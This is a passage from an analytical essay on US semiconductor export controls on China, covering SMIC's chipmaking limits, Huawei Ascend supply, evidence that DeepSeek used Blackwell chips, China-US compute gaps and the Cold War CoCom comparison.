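The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor *k* depends on the process and cannot go below 0.25. The best DUV machines have a wavelength of 193 nm and an aperture of 1.35. With *k* at 0.28, they print lines 40 nm wide. Each line needs a gap of the same width next to it, so the pattern repeats every 80 nm. The finest wires on a 7 nm chip repeat about every 40 nm (the "7 nm" is only a label). EUV light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, can print these wires in one exposure.

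With DUV, the foundry prints every second line, etches it, coats the wafer again, and prints the remaining lines in the gaps. If the second exposure lands a few nanometres off, neighbouring wires may touch. Engineers can avoid this risk by printing coarse ridges, depositing a thin film on the sides of each one, and dissolving the ridges, which leaves two narrow walls in place of each ridge. Repeating the process gives four walls per ridge.

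Either way, each wafer spends longer in the machines, so the plant makes fewer of them, and every added step can introduce defects. Defects are especially costly on big dies. In the simplest model, the yield (the share of dies that work) is

$$\text{yield} = e^{-D \times A}$$

where *D* is the number of defects per square centimetre and *A* is the area of the die. Suppose *D* is 0.2. A phone processor of 1 square centimetre would have a yield of 82%, but an Ascend die, at about 6.6 square centimetres, would have a yield of 27%. Designers can rescue some faulty AI dies by switching off the broken parts. Even so, SMIC earns more from phone chips, and Patel and colleagues give this as the reason why it devoted relatively little of its capacity to Ascends.

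### The Mate 60 Pro

Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a chip made by SMIC, on 29 August 2023, while Commerce Secretary Raimondo was visiting China. Chinese state media presented the phone as proof that sanctions had failed. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* took the chip seriously but drew more cautious conclusions.

The phone did show that SMIC could make a complicated 7 nm processor in quantity. Huawei expected to sell about 20 million phones with the new chips that year. The listings of Huawei and SMIC had failed to keep them from making anything more advanced than 10 nm, and the rules of October 2022 had failed to push Chinese foundries back behind 14 nm.

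The phone was weaker evidence that China had learned to do without foreign technology and that the 2022 rules had therefore failed. SMIC had been working on N+2, the process used to make the phone's processor, since at least early 2020, and was selling simpler 7 nm chips for cryptocurrency mining by July 2022. TSMC had mass-produced 7 nm chips without EUV in 2018, so this was known to be possible. The phone's memory came from SK Hynix in South Korea, which said it had stopped dealing with Huawei. Industry officials told CSIS that Huawei had most likely designed the processor with pirated American software.

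The phone also did not show that SMIC could make large AI dies at an acceptable yield. Huawei was getting those dies from TSMC during 2023 and 2024.

### The machines behind SMIC, and the Toshiba affair

In 2023 industry experts told CSIS that China's toolmakers could supply less than 10% of the kinds of advanced equipment that a 7 nm plant needs. SMIC bought most of the rest legally. From December 2020 American suppliers' licence applications faced a presumption of denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips of 10 nm and below. Hardly any machines met that description, because the same equipment also makes older chips. Between November 2020 and April 2021 the Commerce Department approved 188 licences for sales to SMIC, worth nearly $42 billion.

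Later controls also left gaps. Patel and colleagues report that Japan and the Netherlands often match new American rules six months late or not at all, which gives Chinese firms time to rush through years' worth of orders. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment for its own plants in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

Some machines reached SMIC illegally. In February 2026 the American toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay a fine of about $252 million, the largest the law allowed, for 56 shipments to SMIC worth about $126 million, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026).

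CoCom's most notorious breach also involved machines. In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, agreed to sell the Soviet Union large milling machines for shaping ship propellers, with computer controls from Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker. The goods went directly to the Soviet Union under false descriptions. Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* recounts that Japan's trade ministry registered the machines as older models that CoCom did not restrict, and Norway's listed the controls as spare parts for a civilian plant. The US Navy tracked Soviet submarines by their noise, and a more precisely shaped propeller is quieter.

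Merton's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* values the machines at $17 million and says the sale came to light in 1982, which is too early. The first machines arrived that year, and the suppliers were still adjusting the software on site until 1984. An employee of a Japanese trading firm reported the sale to CoCom in late 1985, and the scandal became public in 1987. In 1988 Congress imposed sanctions that shut Toshiba Machine out of the American market for three years, while its parent, Toshiba, lost only government contracts.

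Members of Congress estimated the damage at $30 billion, nearly 1,800 times the price of the machines. Merton points out that this figure rested mainly on the claim that the United States would have to replace its whole nuclear submarine fleet, which it never did. Soviet submarines had also been getting quieter since the late 1970s, before the machines arrived, so nobody knows how much difference the sale made.

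Sophgo's orders were worth about thirty times as much as the Toshiba machines, before adjusting for inflation, but they gave Huawei dies without the means to make more. The Applied Materials shipments are therefore a closer parallel to the Toshiba case, and they probably did more lasting harm to the controls per dollar than the dies did.

### Leakage and substitution

The dies from TSMC count as leakage and those from SMIC as substitution, at least in the sense that a Chinese company made them. The split between the two in 2025 Ascends depends on which estimates are right. The Commerce Department projected that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascends domestically that year, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025). Combined with SemiAnalysis's total of 805,000, that projection implies that at least three-quarters of the chips used TSMC dies. Using Bloomberg's lower figure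 for the 910C reduces that minimum to a little over half.

Patel and colleagues reject the Commerce projection. They expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and nearly half a million 910Bs, though many of the dies would sit unused for lack of memory. This is hard to reconcile with another estimate in the same article, that Huawei could have built only 1,175,000 Ascends that year from all sources, even with unlimited memory. SMIC's output was probably above the Commerce ceiling, but how far above is unknown.

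SMIC should have had enough capacity to make Huawei's Ascend dies in 2026. SemiAnalysis forecast that it could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month that year, up from 45,000 at the end of 2025. Bloomberg's sources said Huawei planned on up to 1.6 million dies. About 80 fit on a wafer. If 40% of them worked, roughly the yield the Financial Times reported for Huawei's AI chips in early 2025, SMIC would need about 4,200 wafers a month, or 7% of the forecast capacity.

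Memory was the tighter limit. CXMT, China's main maker of ordinary memory chips, was only starting to make high-bandwidth memory, and Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expected it to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026. That is enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, far fewer than in 2025. They thought Huawei could make more than 5 million if memory were unlimited. SemiAnalysis campaigns for tighter memory controls, and its forecast assumed no smuggling, but China's requests in the 2025 trade talks support its view that memory was the main constraint. Chinese officials asked Washington to relax the memory controls, and did not ask for lithography machines or access to TSMC.

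Huawei is responding by developing its own high-bandwidth memory, which it announced in September 2025 for its next generation of chips, the Ascend 950. The version planned for early 2026 moves 1.6 terabytes a second, half as much as the 910C with its foreign memory, and a version planned for the end of that year moves 4 terabytes a second. Although the first version has slower memory than the 910C, it reduces Huawei's reliance on a stockpile of foreign memory that it could not legally refill.

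SMIC has progressed more slowly than its jump to 7 nm suggested. In March 2025 CSIS predicted, as quoted on SemiWiki, that without EUV, Huawei and SMIC would remain at 7 nm "or perhaps a flawed 5 nm technology node for many years." SMIC's next process, N+3, appeared in Huawei phones at the end of 2025. TechInsights found it denser than N+2 but well short of the 5 nm processes that TSMC and Samsung had introduced in 2020.

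Making more advanced chips with DUV takes still more exposures per layer, and SMIC's DUV machines come mostly from ASML. In April 2026, Moolenaar complained that ASML reportedly planned to start shipping certain advanced lithography systems to China by the end of the year (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes*, 2026). China is also trying to build its own lithography machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype EUV machine that generated extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

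## DeepSeek, the gap in computing power and the Soviet comparison

The Chinese company DeepSeek is the usual example of a firm that built strong AI models despite the controls. Liang Wenfeng founded it as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had also founded. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, performed about as well as leading American models. In January 2025 it released R1, a version of V3 that reasons at length before it answers, and many commentators concluded that the controls had failed. DeepSeek says it trained these models on chips that were legal when it bought them.

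### What V3 ran on and what it cost

High-Flyer bought about 10,000 A100s before the October 2022 rules restricted them, and DeepSeek has said it used A100s for early experiments. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a slowed-down version of the H100 that Nvidia could sell freely in China until October 2023. V3 is therefore evidence that BIS set its first threshold badly, not evidence of smuggling. SemiAnalysis believed that DeepSeek also had access to about 10,000 H100s, which required a licence to export to China.

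DeepSeek calculated V3's famous $5.6 million cost by multiplying the 2.788 million hours of chip time it used by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Those hours cover the main training run, further training to handle longer texts, and a brief final tuning. DeepSeek said the figure excludes earlier research and experiments, as heise online's *DeepSeek* points out. It also excludes salaries and the price of the hardware. At $30,000 each, 2,048 chips would cost $61 million, and SemiAnalysis put DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion.

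DeepSeek's V3 did save computing power, though. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares it with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better and took 30.84 million hours on H100s, eleven times as many hours as V3. V3's design explains nearly all of the difference. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token (a short word or part of one) through only a few sections of the network. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters, eleven times as many. Export controls can't stop Chinese companies from coming up with designs like this, but American companies, which have more chips, can use them too.

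Liang did not think good design had made up for the shortage. He said in 2024 that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." Nvidia also helped DeepSeek get more out of the H800s, according to a letter from Representative Moolenaar described in Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026).

### The evidence that V4 used Blackwells

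The evidence is different for V4, which DeepSeek released in April 2026. In December 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Blackwells. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) summarises the allegation that data centres in permitted countries installed the chips and server companies inspected them before the machines were dismantled and shipped to China. Nvidia rejected the story, according to Torre News' *Nvidia refutes report that China's DeepSeek is using its banned Blackwell AI* (2025). Three months later the Supermicro indictment described an equally elaborate scheme.

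In February a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained the model on Blackwells, and that the chips were probably in its data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official expected DeepSeek to remove the technical traces of American chips before releasing the model (Reuters, *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The official would not say how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek did not respond, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*.

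If DeepSeek did try to remove the traces, it missed one. Before training starts, a chip fills the model with random numbers, and their pattern depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. The B200 and B300 have 148 cores, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152. Training changes the numbers without erasing the pattern. In November 2026, Unemployment Labs published *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, a search for such patterns in models that anyone can download. The pattern in V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, matches a B200 or B300, and the one in the larger V4-Pro matches a GB200 or GB300. Patterns in four models from the Chinese companies Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group also match Blackwell chips.

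These matches are very unlikely to be due to chance. In a search of about 6 trillion combinations, the best accidental match should be about 8 standard deviations above random noise. The best matches for the six models were between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it. The method also correctly identified the chip for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. It identifies only the chip on which a developer started a model, but a developer would have little reason to start on Blackwells and then train on something else.

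It cannot show where the chips were. DeepSeek may have used smuggled Blackwells in Inner Mongolia or rented Blackwells abroad. The public evidence for the smuggling is one unnamed official and The Information's unnamed sources. Renting was legal at the time, and Chinese companies did it on a large scale. Unemployment Labs cites a Wall Street Journal report that about 36,000 Blackwells, worth more than $2.5 billion, were going into data centres in Malaysia for ByteDance's use.

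The November 2026 rule on remote access would require a licence for training runs like these. Unemployment Labs estimates that V4-Pro needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells for two to three months. That is over 4,000 H100-equivalents, and the licence requirement starts at about 760. Nvidia has warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could now expose them to lawsuits (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*).

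But 2,500 chips is also a tiny number compared with the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. No plausible level of enforcement will stop a determined Chinese company from getting enough chips for one training run of this size. Controls can only limit how many companies do it, how often they do it, and how much computing power they have left for experiments and serving users.

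A US government panel approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, along with the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

### Huawei chips for serving users, Nvidia chips for training

DeepSeek said it had optimised V4 for Huawei's Ascend chips. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, explains that this does not mean the model was trained on them, although some readers thought it did, because training and inference make different demands on chips. Training consists mostly of arithmetic and requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly. Inference, running the finished model to answer users, depends more on how fast a chip can fetch data from its memory. Cunningham estimates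 that one GB300 does the work of about three Ascend 950DTs in inference, but of eight to ten in training.

Liang made a similar comparison in a private session with investors in July 2026. According to a leaked transcript, he said that DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, equal to about 4,000 Blackwells. Cunningham considers that ratio fair for inference. He thinks the chips could handle all of DeepSeek's paid traffic at the time and much of the tuning after the main training run, but he finds no evidence that they were used for the main run.

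By December DeepSeek was serving large numbers of users on Ascends, and it published the code for doing so, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) gives the company's performance figures. With prompts averaging 98,000 tokens, V4.1 Flash typically starts its answer after 0.28 seconds and then writes 138 tokens a second, which is much faster than anyone reads. Each chip takes in 930,000 tokens a second at full load, but about 97% of those are text the system has already processed and stored, such as the earlier part of a conversation. Each chip processes about 26,000 new tokens a second.

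Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery, says it went further and trained its LongCat-2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Unemployment Labs found no Nvidia pattern in the weights Meituan released, which supports the claim. Cunningham estimates that training took about 10²⁵ operations, roughly three times as many as V3. The model performs well below the leading American models.

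LongCat is the best evidence so far that China can train a large model without Nvidia, but the training may still have depended on TSMC. Meituan said its accelerators had less memory than an H800, and Cunningham infers from this that they were probably Ascend 910Bs or something comparable. TSMC probably made the dies in most 910Bs. If it made the dies in Meituan's accelerators, part of the apparent switch to Chinese chips relied on dies that got past the export controls two or three years earlier.

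Chinese companies are still at a large disadvantage when they train on domestic chips. Cunningham estimates that training a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3, one of the strongest Chinese models of 2026, would take about 49 days on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs and about five days on the same number of GB300s. The final training run may also account for only a fifth or less of the computing power needed to develop a model. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will continue to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

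### Seven months behind in models, two years in data centres

In January 2026 Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to fourteen months. That comparison predates Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4. The lag also depends on more than chips. OpenAI and Anthropic accuse DeepSeek of training its models on their models' answers, which would shorten the lag without adding computing power.

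China is much further behind in computing power. In early 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China 15%, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had about 9% of the world's computing power at the end of that year, since it puts smuggled chips at 3% of the world's total and a third of China's. The two figures come from different methods, so the difference is not evidence that China's share fell. Both are also based on arithmetic speed, which is an incomplete measure of what a chip can do, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cautions.

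Single sites are easier to compare, because satellites can photograph them. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it holds 81,000 H100-equivalents, all of them Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Horinger had about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee, which implies well over a million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 1.3 per H100 in a server of actual H100s.

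The gap can also be measured in years using the same data. According to Epoch AI, the world's largest AI data centre had 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, and the record has doubled every seven months since. Horinger reached 80,000 in August 2026, two years later. Epoch AI expects it to have 141,000 in early 2028, which would put it three years or more behind, since the world record passed that level between September 2024 and February 2025. This comparison rests on a single site, and Chinese companies also use computing power elsewhere. ByteDance's 36,000 Blackwells in Malaysia would come close to matching Horinger's total computing power.

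China's own chip production is growing from almost nothing. High-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's output, and Epoch AI forecasts that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same two years, Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3 times Huawei's to 9 times. Multiplying the two gives a gap in total computing power of about 200 to 1 in 2026 and 100 to 1 in 2028. Huawei's output would double relative to Nvidia's but still be only about 1% as large. If Huawei also obtained ten times as much smuggled memory as China makes for it, its output would rise to about 11% of Nvidia's.

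Defenders of the controls rely on this difference in volume. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that China's shortage will get worse as demand grows, unless Washington relieves it. It estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. BIS has licensed less than a third of that number, and Beijing has let in far fewer.

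### How far behind the Soviet Union was

In 1986 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union had about 10% of America's general-purpose computing power and about 1% of its scientific computing power. China has 15% of AI supercomputer performance, a fifth of the American share. That puts it closer to the United States than the Soviet Union was on either measure. The scientific figure is the better comparison, since scientific computers, like AI chips, did large amounts of calculation for a few demanding users.

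American agencies disagreed about how far behind the Soviet Union was in chips. The Pentagon said the American lead had shrunk from 10–12 years to 4–6, while the CIA put it at eight or nine. The estimates mattered politically because a shrinking lead was an argument for stricter controls.

The two agencies may have been measuring different things. CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) puts Soviet microprocessors four to six years behind. It mainly compares when each country first delivered an equivalent product, and notes that counting volume and quality would add at least several years to the American lead. Companies outside the communist countries shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller. SMIC's 7 nm chips can mislead in the same way, because the date of the first chip is a poor guide to how many good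 ones a factory can make.

The paper also gives an example of poor absorption. In December 1976 a Japanese company handed over a complete factory in Yerevan, in Soviet Armenia, for making plated-wire memory, which the United States used in missile guidance computers. The factory could make 120 million bits a year, but in its first 18 months it produced fewer than eight million, less than 5% of its capacity for that period. Observers blamed the poor quality of Soviet metals, not the Japanese equipment. The Japanese company itself stopped making this kind of memory in 1976.

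The CIA attributed the overall Soviet lag in computing mostly to problems within the Soviet system. Central planning left factories short of components, secrecy kept engineers from learning of each other's work, and managers gained nothing by taking risks on new technology. Some Soviet officials also feared that computers would loosen the state's control of information. But the CIA thought the Soviet Union had enough computers for its most important military projects, so the shortage mainly hurt other users. It expected the gap to widen during the rest of the 1980s, though acquiring a complete Western factory or detailed production know-how could temporarily narrow it in a particular technology.

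### What absorption does to the comparison

*The Cold War History of Export Controls*, by Galeev and Sastry, concludes that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes" because the Soviet Union stayed behind. Galeev and Sastry know that CoCom leaked badly, and they later call its results mixed. Levin, Hsu and Cho at the Hoover Institution, and Merton in his article on Cold War lessons, find little proof that the controls kept the Soviet Union behind. Philip Hanson, who wrote the standard study of Soviet technology acquisition, took a position between these two, that CoCom was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power.

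In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno blame the Soviet lag mainly on poor absorption of foreign technology. They argue that Chinese companies absorb technology well, so the same leaks should help China more, and they expect the controls to weaken over time. They quote the historian Chris Miller, who says that even the best controls only "throw sand in the gears". Lind and Mastanduno find this result disappointing because China still advances, while Miller and other defenders of the controls see slowing China down as the goal.

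Lind and Mastanduno are right that Soviet failures make it hard to credit CoCom with the Soviet lag. If the Yerevan factory could not reach 5% of its capacity with Japanese machines, the Soviet Union would probably have lagged under free trade as well. But their own conclusion about China does not follow from CoCom either, because good absorption has two effects, and they stress only one. In the short run, what a country loses through controls is roughly

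$$\text{loss} = a \times (\text{what it would have bought} - \text{what it gets anyway})$$

where *a* is the share of its purchases that it puts to good use. Suppose a country wants 100 chips and smuggles in 30. If it uses 90% of its chips well, the controls cost it 63 chips' worth of work. If it uses only 30% of them well, they cost it 21. A country that absorbs technology well gains more from every chip that leaks, but it also loses more from every chip that doesn't.

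In the longer term the argument does favour the critics, because a country that absorbs technology well can learn to make its own. This applies much more to machines and know-how than to finished chips, which add only their own computing power. Galeev and Sastry note that China has recruited specialists from TSMC and ASML, while the Soviet Union had almost no access to foreign engineers. China's ability to absorb technology is therefore a good reason to worry about leaks of chipmaking equipment, but a weaker reason to expect chip controls to fail.

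China also absorbs technology unevenly. V3's design and SMIC's 7 nm process show that its engineers can do a great deal with limited equipment, but Chinese companies and local governments have stockpiled AI chips inefficiently. Galeev and Sastry compare this with the Soviet Union, where a truck factory, the state tourism agency and the Olympic Committee might all compete for the same IBM computer.

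CoCom's record therefore cannot settle how much today's controls will hold China back, because the Soviet Union could not make full use of the technology it obtained. The record is better evidence of how governments behave when they run such controls, since their behavior did not depend on Soviet factories. Lind and Mastanduno find that CoCom's lists kept growing, that longer lists were harder to enforce, and that American attempts to punish foreign companies caused crises with allies. Those allies shared an enemy and sold it relatively little, whereas the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea now all have a great deal of trade with China to lose.
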